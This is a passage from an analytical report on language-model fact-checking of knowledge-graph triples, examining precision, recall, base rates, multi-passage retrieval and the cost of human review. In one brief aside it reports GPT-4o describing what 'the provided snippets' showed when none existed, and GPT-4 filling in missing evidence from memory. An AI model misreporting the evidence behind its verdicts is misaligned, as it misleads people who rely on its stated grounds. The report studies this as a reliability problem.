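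A reference checker needs the opposite behaviour in that last case, because its task is to confirm whatever the passage supports. A model that uses its memory to resist false sources will also be prone to confirm true claims that do not appear in its sources, so checking whether a claim is true and checking whether its source supports it require separate verdicts.

### What search results change

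Models may lean on memory when evidence is missing. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, found that searching for more evidence helps with some errors and adds others. They had language models write news stories that contained false details, and they split the stories into claims by hand. GPT-4o judged 697 of these claims, first from memory and then with up to five Google results for each. About three-quarters of the claims were false.

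| GPT-4o's verdict | From memory | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 349 (50%) | 493 (71%) |
| Wrong | 33 (5%) | 92 (13%) |
| None given | 315 (45%) | 112 (16%) |

The gain came entirely from false claims. With search results, GPT-4o correctly rejected 381 of the 532 false claims, up from 206 without them. But it correctly accepted only 112 of the 165 true claims, down from 143, and it wrongly accepted 68 false claims, up from 29. The precision of its "true" verdicts therefore fell from 83% to 62%. The verdicts were scored on whether each claim was true, not on whether a particular passage supported it, but the results show that adding search results can make "true" verdicts less reliable even when overall accuracy rises.

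Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing. Irrelevant results had a similar effect on the model that Pavlíček and colleagues tested.

The search found nothing for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them, and most of these verdicts were correct. Yao and colleagues suggest that the empty list of results prompted the model to guess "false", which would usually be right in this collection. In one reply, about a basketball player's message to a retiring colleague, GPT-4o described what "the provided snippets" indicated, although there were none.

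Some systems are designed to fall back on the model's memory. *KGValidator* (Boylan, Mangla and colleagues, 2024) describes a triple checker that looks up the subject in Wikidata and uses the model's knowledge if the lookup finds nothing. That was risky with the older models they tested. From memory alone, GPT-3.5 accepted at least 97% of the true triples in five collections, but its precision was only 50% to 63% because it also accepted most of the false ones. With Wikidata and web pages as context, its accuracy on triples from CoDEx rose from 54% to 91%. But CoDEx comes from Wikidata, so the lookup could often return the fact being checked. On a collection of medical triples, where relevant pages were hard to find, the same context brought no improvement.

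### When the evidence contains the answer

The same difficulty affects a much larger study of political claims, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models worked from memory, with web search where they had it, or with summaries from a curated database. The scores below are macro F1, averaged over the six ratings. The last two columns show results with six summaries per claim.

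| Model | Memory only | Web search | Curated summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The summaries raised the score by an average of 233% across all the models. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it.

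Their design can't establish that much, because a model could score well without weighing any evidence. The summaries came from PolitiFact's own articles about the claims, and each ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The six supplied summaries included the one for the claim under test 98% of the time, so a model could find it and copy the rating. Web search offered a similar shortcut. When GPT-4o searched without the summaries, 46% of its answers linked to the original PolitiFact article. Gemini almost never cited a page, which may explain why search did not help it.

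The results show that models usually replace a poor guess from memory with a clear answer from a text. They were much less reliable when the text did not contain the answer. DeVerna and colleagues told the models to reply "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, but the models often chose a rating anyway when the database search failed to return the matching summary.

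## False confirmations and why they call for human review

A wrong confirmation by the triple checker adds a reference to the database, while a missed confirmation leaves it unchanged. Adam and Kliegr call for human oversight because of the wrong confirmations.

They give this conclusion in a single sentence, as their own view, and allow that 88% precision may be enough for some uses. The design of their system supplies the rest of the argument:

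1. About one confirmation in eight (12%) is wrong.
2. Each wrong confirmation attaches a source to a claim that the source does not support. If the claim is also false, it now looks better established than before.
3. Nobody is likely to check a confirmed claim again, because the system looks only for claims that lack a reference.
4. A person should therefore check each confirmation before it enters the database.

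In this system, a claim that the checker misses stays in the queue, and the checker may find a reference for it next time. A wrongly confirmed claim leaves the queue for good. A reader could still open the saved passage and notice the mistake, but software that uses the database would not normally detect it.

Some false confirmations do more harm than others. GPT-4's false confirmation about bioluminescence only added a useless reference to a true claim. A false confirmation is worse when it gives a false claim a source, because people may then rely on the claim.

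The figure of one in eight is the weakest step, because it depends on the even split between supported and unsupported triples in BioRED-Verify.

### Precision and the base rate

Let *r* be the checker's recall, *f* its false positive rate and *p* the base rate. Out of *N* claims, *Np* have support, and the checker confirms *rNp* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) claims have no support, and it wrongly confirms *fN*(1 − *p*). Precision is therefore *rNp* / (*rNp* + *fN*(1 − *p*)), and *N* cancels out:

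precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

On BioRED-Verify, *r* was 0.444 and *f* was 0.062. If both rates stay the same, 1,000 claims produce the following results.

| Base rate | Correct confirmations | False confirmations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 422 | 3 | 99.3% |
| 50% | 222 | 31 | 88% |
| 20% | 89 | 50 | 64% |
| 10% | 44 | 56 | 44% |

The checker confirms 44.4% of supported claims and 6.2% of unsupported ones. At a base rate of 95%, it confirms 422 of the 950 supported claims and 3 of the 50 unsupported ones, so only 3 of its 425 confirmations are wrong. At a base rate of 10%, it confirms 44 of the 100 supported claims and 56 of the 900 unsupported ones, so more than half of its confirmations are wrong. The checker's confirmation rates are the same in both cases, but the second list of 1,000 claims contains 18 times as many unsupported ones.

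The same calculation is easier with odds. A confirmation multiplies the odds that a claim has support by *r*/*f*, which is about 7 for this checker. At a base rate of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9 before a confirmation and roughly 7 to 9 after it, which is a probability of 44%. When the base rate is below about 12%, most confirmations are wrong.

Researchers can seldom watch this happen, because they rarely know which of the items a detector accepted are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found an exception in finance. Their detector, which is not a language model, looked for US economic announcements by picking out sharp moves in stock-index futures, and official calendars showed which detections were real. They ran it on three sets of dates:

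- On the Federal Reserve's scheduled meeting dates, every date had an announcement and none of the detections were false.
- On the first Friday of each month, 82% of the dates had a jobs report and 9% of the detections were false.
- On business days 6 to 16 of each month, about 10% of the dates had an inflation report and 82% of the detections were false.

Averaging the precision from the first two sets would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third. The actual figure was 18.3%, and the formula predicted 17.7%. As Huang and colleagues point out, a test on almost entirely genuine cases provides very little information about the false positive rate, because few of its cases could produce a false positive. BioRED-Verify's even split avoids this problem.

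Language models that look for invented references in research papers also lose much of their precision when few references are fake. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested twelve such models without search tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the fake references and wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones, rates close to those of the triple checker. In the main test set, where 54% of the references were fake, about 92% of its flags were right. If only 2% of references are fake, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, that share falls to about 16%. No other independent tool they tested did better at that base rate.

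### Where real collections fall

Published error rates give more support for treating a curated knowledge graph as the 95% case than for treating a list of machine-proposed facts as the 10% or 20% case.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) used samples from curated graphs that people had already checked. In the sample from YAGO, a general-purpose graph, 99% of the facts were correct, compared with 85% in the sample from DBpedia, which takes its facts from Wikipedia. Averages like these can hide areas with high error rates. *Typing Errors in Factual Knowledge Graphs* (2021) examined how DBpedia classifies entities by type and estimated that at least 27% of entities had a wrong type. The error rate was under 15% for mayors and 73% for programming languages.

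Machine-proposed facts have become much more accurate. For *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write down what it knew as 100 million triples. An automatic check of 1,000 of them against the web found 75.5% true and 19.5% false. A successor, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), has 38 million triples, and human judges rated 94.5% of a sample of 200 as true and 2% as false. That is closer to a curated graph than to the 10% case. Triples that software extracts from text can be less reliable. In *GraphMERT* (2025), language-model judges accepted 68.8% of the triples from the better of two methods.

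Low base rates occur when the questions are hard for the model answering them. *HalluScan* (2026) reports that small models gave wrong answers to 93% of the adversarial questions in TruthfulQA, but to only 2.5% of a set of multiple-choice questions on everyday science.

The table applies the triple checker's *r* and *f* to these figures, treating the share of correct claims as the base rate.

| Collection | Share correct | Resulting precision |
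|---|---|---|
| YAGO sample | 99% | 99.9% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | 94.5% | 99% |
| DBpedia sample | 85% | 98% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | 75.5% | 96% |
| GraphMERT triples | 68.8% | 94% |
| Small models' answers to TruthfulQA | 7% | 35% |

On most of these collections, the checker's confirmations would be more reliable than they were on BioRED-Verify. But the calculation overstates their reliability because it uses the share of claims that are true, when the formula needs the share that the retrieved passage supports. The second share is smaller because a search often returns nothing useful for a true claim.

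Suppose that 990 of 1,000 claims in a curated graph are true and that the search finds a supporting passage for 600 of them. The base rate is then the 60% of claims with a supporting passage, not the 99% that are true, and precision is 91%. Of the 400 unsupported claims, 390 are true and 10 are false. If the checker is equally likely to confirm either kind, 39 of every 40 false confirmations attach a useless reference to a true claim, and the other attaches one to a false claim. A high share of true claims therefore protects the database much better from sourced falsehoods than from bad references.

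Triples are more likely to be supported when a model has just extracted them from the text used as evidence. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes a check of 6,014 such triples, of which 2.4% went beyond the evidence or distorted it.

How much trust a confirmation deserves also depends on which claims are checked. The triple checker's queue contains only Wikidata statements without references, which may be less accurate than the rest. Adam and Kliegr want to narrow the queue further, because people believe most Wikidata entries to be true and checking them all would waste effort. They suggest, for example, starting with the more than one million statements whose multiple values may conflict. A larger share of the queue would then be false, so the checker could catch more errors, but each confirmation would deserve less trust than one for a statement drawn from the whole graph.

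### Error rates that change with the task

The formula assumes that *r* and *f* stay fixed when the checker moves to new material, but they may not. Precision depends on the ratio between them, so doubling *f* lowers precision as much as halving *r*. If *f* rose from 6.2% to 12.4%, precision would fall from 99.3% to 98.5% at a base rate of 95%, from 88% to 78% at 50%, and from 44% to 28% at 10%.

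A rise of that size is plausible. The errors left in a well-kept graph are those that earlier checks missed, so they are probably harder to spot than BioRED-Verify's random replacements. Kim and colleagues found much larger shifts in their reference checkers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real references to older papers but 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were published after its training data ended. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate of wrong flags by 10 to 37 percentage points but barely affected the ranking of the models.

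Easier material can improve these rates. *Beyond Questions* (2026), which used a language model to judge triples against reference texts, reports that the model confirmed nearly all the facts stated in Wikipedia and almost never accepted false ones. With *f* close to zero, there would be few false confirmations even if the base rate were low.

The safest course is to measure precision on the task itself. A person can do this by checking a random sample of the checker's confirmations, without knowing *r*, *f* or *p*. If 24 out of 200 are wrong, the true share of wrong confirmations is probably between about 8% and 17%. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) similarly uses human-labelled random samples to estimate, with a margin of error, how many links between text and database entries are correct.

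Software is a poor substitute for human review at this step. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, call language models unreliable as direct estimators of a knowledge graph's accuracy. Comparing facts with an existing database can also mislead. In *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025), an automatic comparison with Wikidata flagged 26 of 76 facts from a language model as contradictions, but a manual check showed that 24 were false alarms. In one, the software had looked up the 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play and rejected Shakespeare as the author.

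### When a review pays

Knowing the precision is only half of the decision, because errors and reviews both have a cost. Reviewing a confirmation prevents a loss only if the confirmation is wrong and the reviewer notices. On average, a review therefore pays when

(1 − precision) × cost of an error × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of the review.

If the reviewer catches every error, reviewing confirmations is worthwhile when an error costs more than the cost of a review divided by (1 − precision). That threshold is about 8 times the cost of a review at 88% precision, about 137 times at 99.3%, and less than twice at 44%. These multiples are also the average number of confirmations a reviewer has to read to find one error. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, each multiple doubles.

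How long a review takes depends on what the reviewer has to do. According to Shami and colleagues, an expert who consults several outside sources can take several minutes to check a single triple. Reading one saved passage should be quicker, but it does not show whether the passage is right.

Suppose the checker has processed a million claims and each confirmation takes two minutes to review. At a base rate of 95%, the checker produces about 425,000 confirmations. Reviewing them all would take about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work for one person, and would remove about 3,100 errors, one every four and a half hours. At a base rate of 10%, it produces only 100,000 confirmations. Reviewing those would take about 3,300 hours and remove 56,000 errors, one every three and a half minutes.

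Even in the slow case, review can be worth the effort. Adam and Kliegr expect their method to be most useful for specialised biological graphs such as Monarch, which connects genes with observable traits and diseases across species. If one false link between a gene and a disease wasted a researcher's 40-hour week, it would take up as much time as 1,200 reviews. Reviewing every confirmation would then save more time than it took at 99.3% precision, even if reviewers caught only one error in five.

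Skipping full review is just as reasonable for a minor reference in a general-purpose graph. If a useless link beneath a true statement about an actor's awards wastes five minutes of one reader's time, the error takes up as much time as two and a half reviews. Full review would be wasteful at 88% precision and much more so at 99.3%, and the reviewers could instead find references for claims that have none. It would be worthwhile only on a list with a very low base rate.

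In checks for invented references in research papers, errors are serious and precision is low. Kim and colleagues describe a flag as an accusation against a named author, and at realistic base rates most flags are false. They therefore recommend treating a flag as a prompt for human review, not as a finding. The verdict in this case is "fake" rather than "supported", but the same rule applies to any verdict that someone intends to act on.

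Adam and Kliegr call for a cost-benefit analysis of large-scale checking but do not carry one out, and their 12% figure alone cannot settle whether to review every confirmation. If half the claims lack support, the figure justifies reviewing every confirmation when an error costs more than about eight reviews. The cost of an error also varies within a single collection, so the rule can favour reviewing some confirmations and accepting the rest.

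## When low recall on one passage is acceptable, and what wider search costs

Adam and Kliegr call a recall of 44% satisfactory because a claim usually needs only one reference and several documents can typically provide it, especially with web search. A checker that misses the support in one document may still find it in another. BioRED-Verify gave the model one abstract per triple, so the 44% is its chance of recognising support in a single passage. The live system reads up to five web pages per claim and can confirm the claim from any of them.

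Searching more pages improves recall only if supporting passages exist, the search finds them, and the model does not make the same mistake on all of them. Each extra page also gives the model another chance to confirm an unsupported claim.

### Several chances to confirm a claim

Suppose a search returns *n* passages that all support a claim, and the model recognises the support in each with probability *r*. If its errors are independent, it misses the claim only when it misses all *n* passages, which has probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. Recall is therefore

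1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

By the same reasoning, if a claim is unsupported and the model wrongly accepts each of *n* passages with probability *f*, the model confirms the claim at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. The rates from BioRED-Verify (*r* = 44.4%, *f* = 6.2%) give the following results.

| Passages per claim | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 50% base rate | Precision at a 10% base rate |
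|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 6.2% | 88% | 44% |
| 2 | 69% | 12.1% | 85% | 39% |
| 3 | 83% | 17.5% | 83% | 34% |
| 5 | 95% | 27.5% | 78% | 28% |

Using five passages instead of one roughly doubles recall but more than quadruples the false positive rate. If half the claims have support, precision falls by ten points, which may be acceptable in exchange for finding nearly every supported claim. If only one claim in ten has support, nearly three-quarters of the confirmations are wrong.

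The table counts claims, but the system stores a reference for every page it accepts, and these references can be less reliable than the claims. Suppose only one of the five pages supports a claim. On average, the checker then stores 0.44 correct references and 0.25 wrong ones (four pages at 6.2% each), so 36% of the references for such claims are wrong. Confirming the claim is still correct, but a reader who follows a reference may find that the page doesn't support it.

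### Mistakes that repeat from one passage to the next

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because some claims are hard to confirm from any passage. BioRED-Verify covers twelve combinations of relation and entity types, and recall differed greatly between them. Applying the formula to each combination separately and adding up the results gives a recall of 75% instead of 83% for three passages, and 85% instead of 95% for five. The false positive rate for five passages also rises less, to 22% instead of 27.5%. Claims within each combination probably differ too, so recall and the false positive rate may both rise even less than this.

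Retrieving more passages fixes some misses but not others. If the model rejects an abstract because the abstract uses a different name for a gene, another page may use the expected name. But a model that does not recognise treatment as a "negative correlation" will reject every page reporting that the drug treats the disease. A system that judges paragraphs one at a time has a similar problem when support is spread over two paragraphs. Pavlíček and colleagues found two claims that two passages supported jointly. The model reached the right verdict on both claims but marked each passage as only partial support, and a rule that required one fully supporting passage then cancelled the verdicts.

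They also gave ten language models identical passages for 215 claims that annotators had labelled as supported or refuted, and counted how often each model answered "not enough information". No model gave that answer for 76 of the claims, while at least seven of the ten gave it for 26. If the models had erred independently at their individual rates, the first group would have had about 16 claims and the second fewer than one. Nobody checked whether the passages contained the full evidence, so those for the 26 claims may have been inadequate. If so, better passages would help, but asking another model about the same ones would not.

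In the extreme case, five websites reprint the same press release, and the checker has little more chance of recognising the support than it would with one. If it misreads the release, it may attach five references that look like independent confirmation. The system accepted two pages as support for Václav Havel's Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize. Both announced later winners and mentioned him in passing, so they may have drawn on the same list.

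### Passages that do not mention the claim

The calculation above treats every passage as equally likely to mislead the model, which can't be true of whole web pages. If five pages contain 100 paragraphs and the model has an independent 6.2% chance of wrongly accepting each one, it will confirm almost every unsupported claim. To wrongly confirm only 6.2% of unsupported claims, it would have to wrongly accept only about 0.06% of the paragraphs.

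Unrelated text seems to mislead models much less often than text on the claim's subject. In the smaller collections that Pavlíček and colleagues searched, 39 of the claims that the evidence could not settle had no text on their subject, and the system got one of them wrong. Another 26 had related passages, and the system got 15 of those wrong. Some of these errors were "refuted" verdicts, so the figures are not false positive rates.

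Models are more likely to wrongly accept a claim when a related passage leaves it open than when the passage contradicts it. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) reports that language models judged 15.4% of legal claims to be supported when the evidence was missing, but only 4.3% when the evidence refuted the claim. The gap was larger for Llama 3 70B in Adam and Kliegr's test on everyday sentences, where it accepted 63 of 310 statements that the given sentence left open but only 4 of 344 that the sentence contradicted.

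Search engines tend to return related pages first, so the next few results are often about the right person or drug but don't contain the particular fact. These pages are the most likely to produce a false confirmation.

### Finding a passage and recognising its support

A live system can miss a true claim because the search found no supporting passage or because the model did not recognise one. Its overall recall is the product of two shares:

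recall on true claims = share for which the search finds support × share of those that the checker confirms

If the search finds support for 60% of true claims and the model recognises that support 44% of the time, the system correctly confirms 27% of true claims. Raising recognition to 95% increases this to 57%, but only a better search can take it above 60%. The 44% from BioRED-Verify measures only how often the model recognises support, not how often the search finds it.

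The choice of sources greatly affects the first share. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes a comparison in which the same checker judged claims from computer-written biographies against web search results and against the subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all of those that Wikipedia did. Some claims counted as missing from the article may be in it, but outside the passages that the software selected.

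Adam and Kliegr report that their Wikipedia method has lower recall than web search. The method also requires the model to accept both a Wikipedia paragraph and the source cited there. If the model recognises the support in each text 44% of the time, independently, it recognises both only 20% of the time. False confirmations fall more sharply, from 6.2% to 0.4%, so requiring two confirmations raises precision but lowers recall. The gain in precision is smaller if the model makes the same mistake on both texts. In the bioluminescence example, GPT-4 supplied the missing half of the comparison from memory, and it could do that with any text.

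Even a broad web search finds only part of the available information. For 100 subjects, *Beyond Questions* compared the facts in the first 20 web documents with those in longer lists of results. The first 20 contained 55% of the information found in 50 documents and 41% of that found in 200. These searches were for a subject in general, so a search for one particular fact may do better. But Adam and Kliegr use only the top five results and exclude any PDF files among them.

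A system can also have the right document but fail to show the model the relevant part. The *Beyond Questions* checker receives only the ten passages that best match a triple, each at most 500 characters long. It confirmed 91.5% of triples extracted from Wikipedia articles, even though those articles were in the collection it searched. It confirmed 56% of triples extracted from web search snippets, which the paper attributes mostly to missed passages and to poor or off-topic triples. The checker left unconfirmed a claim that Derozio Memorial College is in Rajarhat, because the retrieved passages mentioned only that the college is in Kolkata, the city that includes Rajarhat.

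The wording of a query also affects what a search finds. *AgentKGV* (2026) points out that documents rarely express facts in the standard form of a triple, which makes a single search unreliable. Its system rewrites a triple as ordinary-language queries over several rounds. Adam and Kliegr plan to add details from connected Wikidata statements to their queries so that the search can distinguish between things with the same name.

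Such confusion can account for most of a system's apparent errors. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, trace 24 of the 26 apparent contradictions in their Wikidata comparison to mix-ups like the one over *Hamlet*. Wikidata had no record of another 13 facts. The comparison also verified none of the nine facts about who influenced whom, because Wikidata covers such relations poorly.

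Searching repeatedly did not help much when Pavlíček and colleagues tried it on their full Wikipedia collection. They used 128 claims for which annotators had marked supporting or refuting evidence.

| Search method | Model calls per claim | Claims for which the model received complete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One search | about 1 | 109 of 128 |
| One search, with a follow-up if the model asks for it | about 2.3 | 110 of 128 |
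| Separate searches for up to three questions, with follow-ups | about 4.6 | 112 of 128 |
| An agent that chooses its own searches | about 8 to 9 | 85 of 128 |

None of the more resource-intensive methods clearly improved accuracy. The agent found complete evidence for 98 claims but omitted part of it from its final selection for 13 of them. The gain was small partly because the first search already used both keywords and meaning. Searching by keywords alone found complete evidence for only 86 claims, so a system with a simple search has more to gain from improving it.

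When evidence is easy to find, most misses occur because the system fails to recognise what the evidence shows. With the small collections, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that annotators had labelled as supported or refuted, and in 33 of those cases the model had the complete evidence. The model was too cautious in 15 of the 33, and in the other 18 an automatic safeguard cancelled the model's firm verdict. One safeguard, meant for claims about what somebody had said, reviewed a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" because it parsed "states" as a verb.

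### Claims with only one source

Low recall is easiest to justify for well-known facts, such as a president's awards, because many pages repeat them. Adam and Kliegr expect their method to be most useful for specialised biological databases, where low recall is hardest to justify because a link between a gene and a rare disease may appear in only one paper. Further searching will then return only related papers that do not report the link, so recall stays at 44% at best while each extra page raises the risk of a false confirmation.

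Their argument therefore combines recall measured on biomedical abstracts with an abundance of sources more typical of general knowledge. They expect the model to do better on general topics, so the argument might hold there, but they did not measure how many pages support a typical Wikidata statement. Someone could estimate this by sampling true statements and counting the independent pages in the search results that support each one.

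Some evidence may be impossible to find. Pavlíček and colleagues also used 99 real-world claims whose annotations cited web pages. The archive they searched contained none of the cited pages for 33 of these claims. Other pages might have provided the evidence, but if a claim has only one source and that page is missing, no checker can confirm it.

### What "not confirmed" means

Low recall is a much bigger problem for someone using the checker to find errors. Suppose a collection contains 950 true claims and 50 false ones, every true claim has one supporting passage, and no false claim has any. At the rates measured on BioRED-Verify, the checker would leave 528 true claims and 47 false ones unconfirmed. About 8% of the unconfirmed claims would be false, compared with 5% of the whole collection, so a lack of confirmation is very weak evidence that a claim is false.

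More passages make the verdict more informative, but only if the search works well. In the last row of this table, the search finds no support for 40% of the true claims, and the checker treats those claims like false ones.

| Situation | Unconfirmed claims | False claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting passage for each true claim | 575 | 47 (8%) |
| Five supporting passages for each true claim, independent errors | 87 | 36 (42%) |
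| Five passages, but none with support for 40% of true claims | 342 | 36 (11%) |

With five good passages per true claim, a person could read 87 claims and find 36 errors. The checker would wrongly confirm the other 14 errors, compared with three when it reads one passage. In practice, repeated mistakes and failed searches would lower the 42% towards the figures in the other rows.

Treating unconfirmed claims as errors can be misleading. In the audit described in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, human annotators upheld only 65% of VeriScore's rejections but a much larger share of its confirmations. VeriScore gives a true claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one, and many of the claims it rejected were supported by the evidence shown to the annotators. Of the 40 facts that Garrido-Merchán and Puente could not verify automatically, at least 24 were correct.

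Searching for errors requires a separate "refuted" verdict based on text that conflicts with the claim. The checking instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026) allow this verdict only if the evidence explicitly states something incompatible with the claim. According to the paper, a judge without that rule treats claims the evidence doesn't mention as contradicted, and so marks too many claims as false. The triple checker cannot give a "refuted" verdict, because its answer (c) covers both paragraphs that contradict a triple and paragraphs that do not mention it.

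### Accepting one confirming paragraph

The same limitation affects confirmed claims. The system confirms a claim if one page supports it, even if the other four contradict it, and it keeps no record of the disagreement. Adam and Kliegr assume that sources rarely contradict themselves. That may be true of a single page, but the system also relies on one confirmation when it checks a claim against separate pages, which are more likely to disagree.

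In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) measured how often facts in Wikipedia contradict each other. Their software searched for contradictions to 700 randomly chosen facts and flagged 44 of the facts, of which people confirmed 23. They conclude that at least 3.3% (±1.7 percentage points) of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims with verdicts based on Wikipedia, they found contradicting evidence for 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported. In one example, a French nobleman received a newly created title in 1515, but a table in another article dates the title 23 years earlier. A checker that stops at the first supporting passage could confirm either date.

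When a model looks for contradictions, one over-cautious verdict could disqualify a whole document. Adam and Kliegr raise this concern, and their results on everyday sentences support it. Llama 3 70B labelled 30 of the 310 undecided pairs, almost 10%, as contradictions. At that rate, a page with ten such paragraphs would have a 64% chance of being rejected by mistake. Paragraphs on unrelated subjects would probably cause fewer false alarms, but a web page can contain dozens of them.

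Comparing only the most relevant passages seems safer. Pavlíček and colleagues gave their model at most eight passages and used a rule that cancelled a firm verdict if the model had marked both supporting and refuting passages. The rule also cancelled "conflicting evidence" verdicts without both. In the small collections, it changed five verdicts, all of which had been wrong. Five cases are too few to show how the rule would perform elsewhere.

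A checker can also report a conflict without rejecting the claim. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes a "conflicting" verdict and instructs the model not to let repeated or copied passages outweigh contrary evidence. The triple checker could similarly keep reading after a confirmation and store any contradicting paragraph beside the supporting one. This would require more computation and an extra answer in the prompt, but the checker would keep its recall and a reviewer could see both passages.

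## How errors vary with the kinds of entity and relation

The overall figures for BioRED-Verify, 88% precision and 44% recall, combine very different results from twelve groups of triples. Adam and Kliegr grouped the triples by relation (positive or negative correlation) and by the types of the two entities, such as a chemical and a disease. Recall was 84% in one group and 11% in another, and most of the false confirmations came from a single group.

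### BioRED-Verify by group

Each group has equal numbers of supported and unsupported triples. The 95% intervals in brackets were calculated from the published counts with Wilson's method and show the range of underlying rates that would fit those counts. A variant is a particular change in a gene.

| Relation and entity types | Supported triples | False confirmations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
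| **Positive correlation** | **1,019** | **92** | **86% (84–89)** | **58% (55–61)** |
| Chemical–disease | 396 | 14 | 93% (88–96) | 44% (40–49) |
| Variant–disease | 238 | 65 | 76% (70–80) | 84% (79–89) |
| Gene–gene | 167 | 7 | 93% (87–97) | 58% (51–65) |
| Chemical–gene | 124 | 2 | 97% (89–99) | 51% (42–59) |
| Chemical–chemical | 51 | 1 | 96% (82–99) | 53% (40–66) |
| Gene–disease | 43 | 3 | 89% (73–96) | 58% (43–72) |
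| **Negative correlation** | **700** | **15** | **92% (87–95)** | **25% (22–28)** |
| Chemical–disease | 278 | 1 | 97% (87–100) | 13% (10–18) |
| Chemical–gene | 184 | 10 | 89% (80–94) | 42% (35–49) |
| Chemical–chemical | 110 | 0 | 100% (82–100) | 16% (11–24) |
| Gene–gene | 69 | 4 | 88% (73–95) | 42% (31–54) |
| Gene–disease | 46 | 0 | 100% (57–100) | 11% (5–23) |
| Variant–disease | 13 | 0 | 100% (70–100) | 69% (42–87) |

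The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the intervals treat the triples as independent and many of them share an abstract.

Positive correlations between a variant and a disease make up 14% of the triples but account for 65 of the 107 false confirmations. The checker wrongly confirmed 27% of the unsupported triples in this group, compared with 2.8% in the other eleven groups. Without this group, precision is 93% overall, 93% for positive correlations and 92% for negative ones, so the difference between the two relations almost disappears.

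The difference is larger when few claims have support. A confirmation multiplies the odds of support by about 3 in the variant–disease group and by about 13 elsewhere. If only 20% of claims had support, 44% of confirmations would be right in the variant–disease group, compared with 77% elsewhere.

Yet the checker's balanced accuracy in telling supported variant–disease triples from unsupported ones was 79%, higher than in any other group except the one with only 13 supported triples. It confirmed triples more readily in this group, accepting 56% of them, compared with 20% elsewhere. Adam and Kliegr point out that this group has the lowest precision and the highest recall among the positive correlations, which is what a looser standard would produce.

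It is unknown why the model accepted altered triples more often here. Some of the substituted diseases may have been closely related to the original, such as a broader name for it or one of its symptoms. The abstract would then appear to support the altered triple, or would actually support it, in which case the label is wrong. Reading the model's 65 published replies could test this explanation. Substituting objects caused fewer errors in *Beyond Questions*, where a newer model accepted only 2.2% of 3,065 Wikipedia triples whose object came from another triple with the same relation.

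### Which differences are larger than chance

The gap in recall between positive and negative correlations is far too large to be due to chance, but part of it comes from differences in the kinds of entity they involve. Variant–disease triples, which the checker confirmed readily, make up 23% of the positive correlations and 2% of the negative ones. Without them, recall is 50% for positive correlations and 24% for negative ones, so about three-quarters of the gap remains.

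The remaining gap comes mainly from three pairs of entity types. Between the two relations, recall fell from 44% to 13% for chemicals and diseases, from 53% to 16% for pairs of chemicals, and from 58% to 11% for genes and diseases. The evidence of a difference is weaker for chemicals and genes and for pairs of genes, because the intervals for the two relations overlap.

In the smallest group, negative correlations between variants and diseases, the checker confirmed none of the 13 unsupported claims, but a false positive rate as high as 23% would also fit that result. The precision intervals for the eleven groups other than positive variant–disease all overlap, so the table gives no good reason to rank them.

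### Why the checker misses negative correlations

These counts show where the errors are but not what caused them. Adam and Kliegr read the model's replies and described several common mistakes but did not count them by group.

The wording of the relation may explain much of the low recall for chemicals and diseases. BioRED labels treatments as "negative correlation", a phrase that an abstract about a drug may not contain. An abstract reporting that a chemical reduces a gene's activity is worded more like the label, which may be why recall was 42% for chemicals and genes. Rerunning the drug triples with "treats" in place of "negative correlation" would test this directly.

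Under the loose rule, the smaller entailment model that Adam and Kliegr used for comparison had slightly higher recall for negative correlations (7.9%) than for positive ones (4.8%). Both figures are very low, but the difference suggests that negative correlations are not harder for every checker. Their difficulty may depend on the model and the prompt.

A negative correlation is also different from a negated sentence. "The drug reduces inflammation" reports a negative correlation, while "the drug did not reduce inflammation" denies that correlation. BioRED-Verify measures how well the checker handles reported negative correlations. It provides little evidence about how the checker handles denials, because its false triples do not include claims whose abstracts deny the stated relation.

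### Negation

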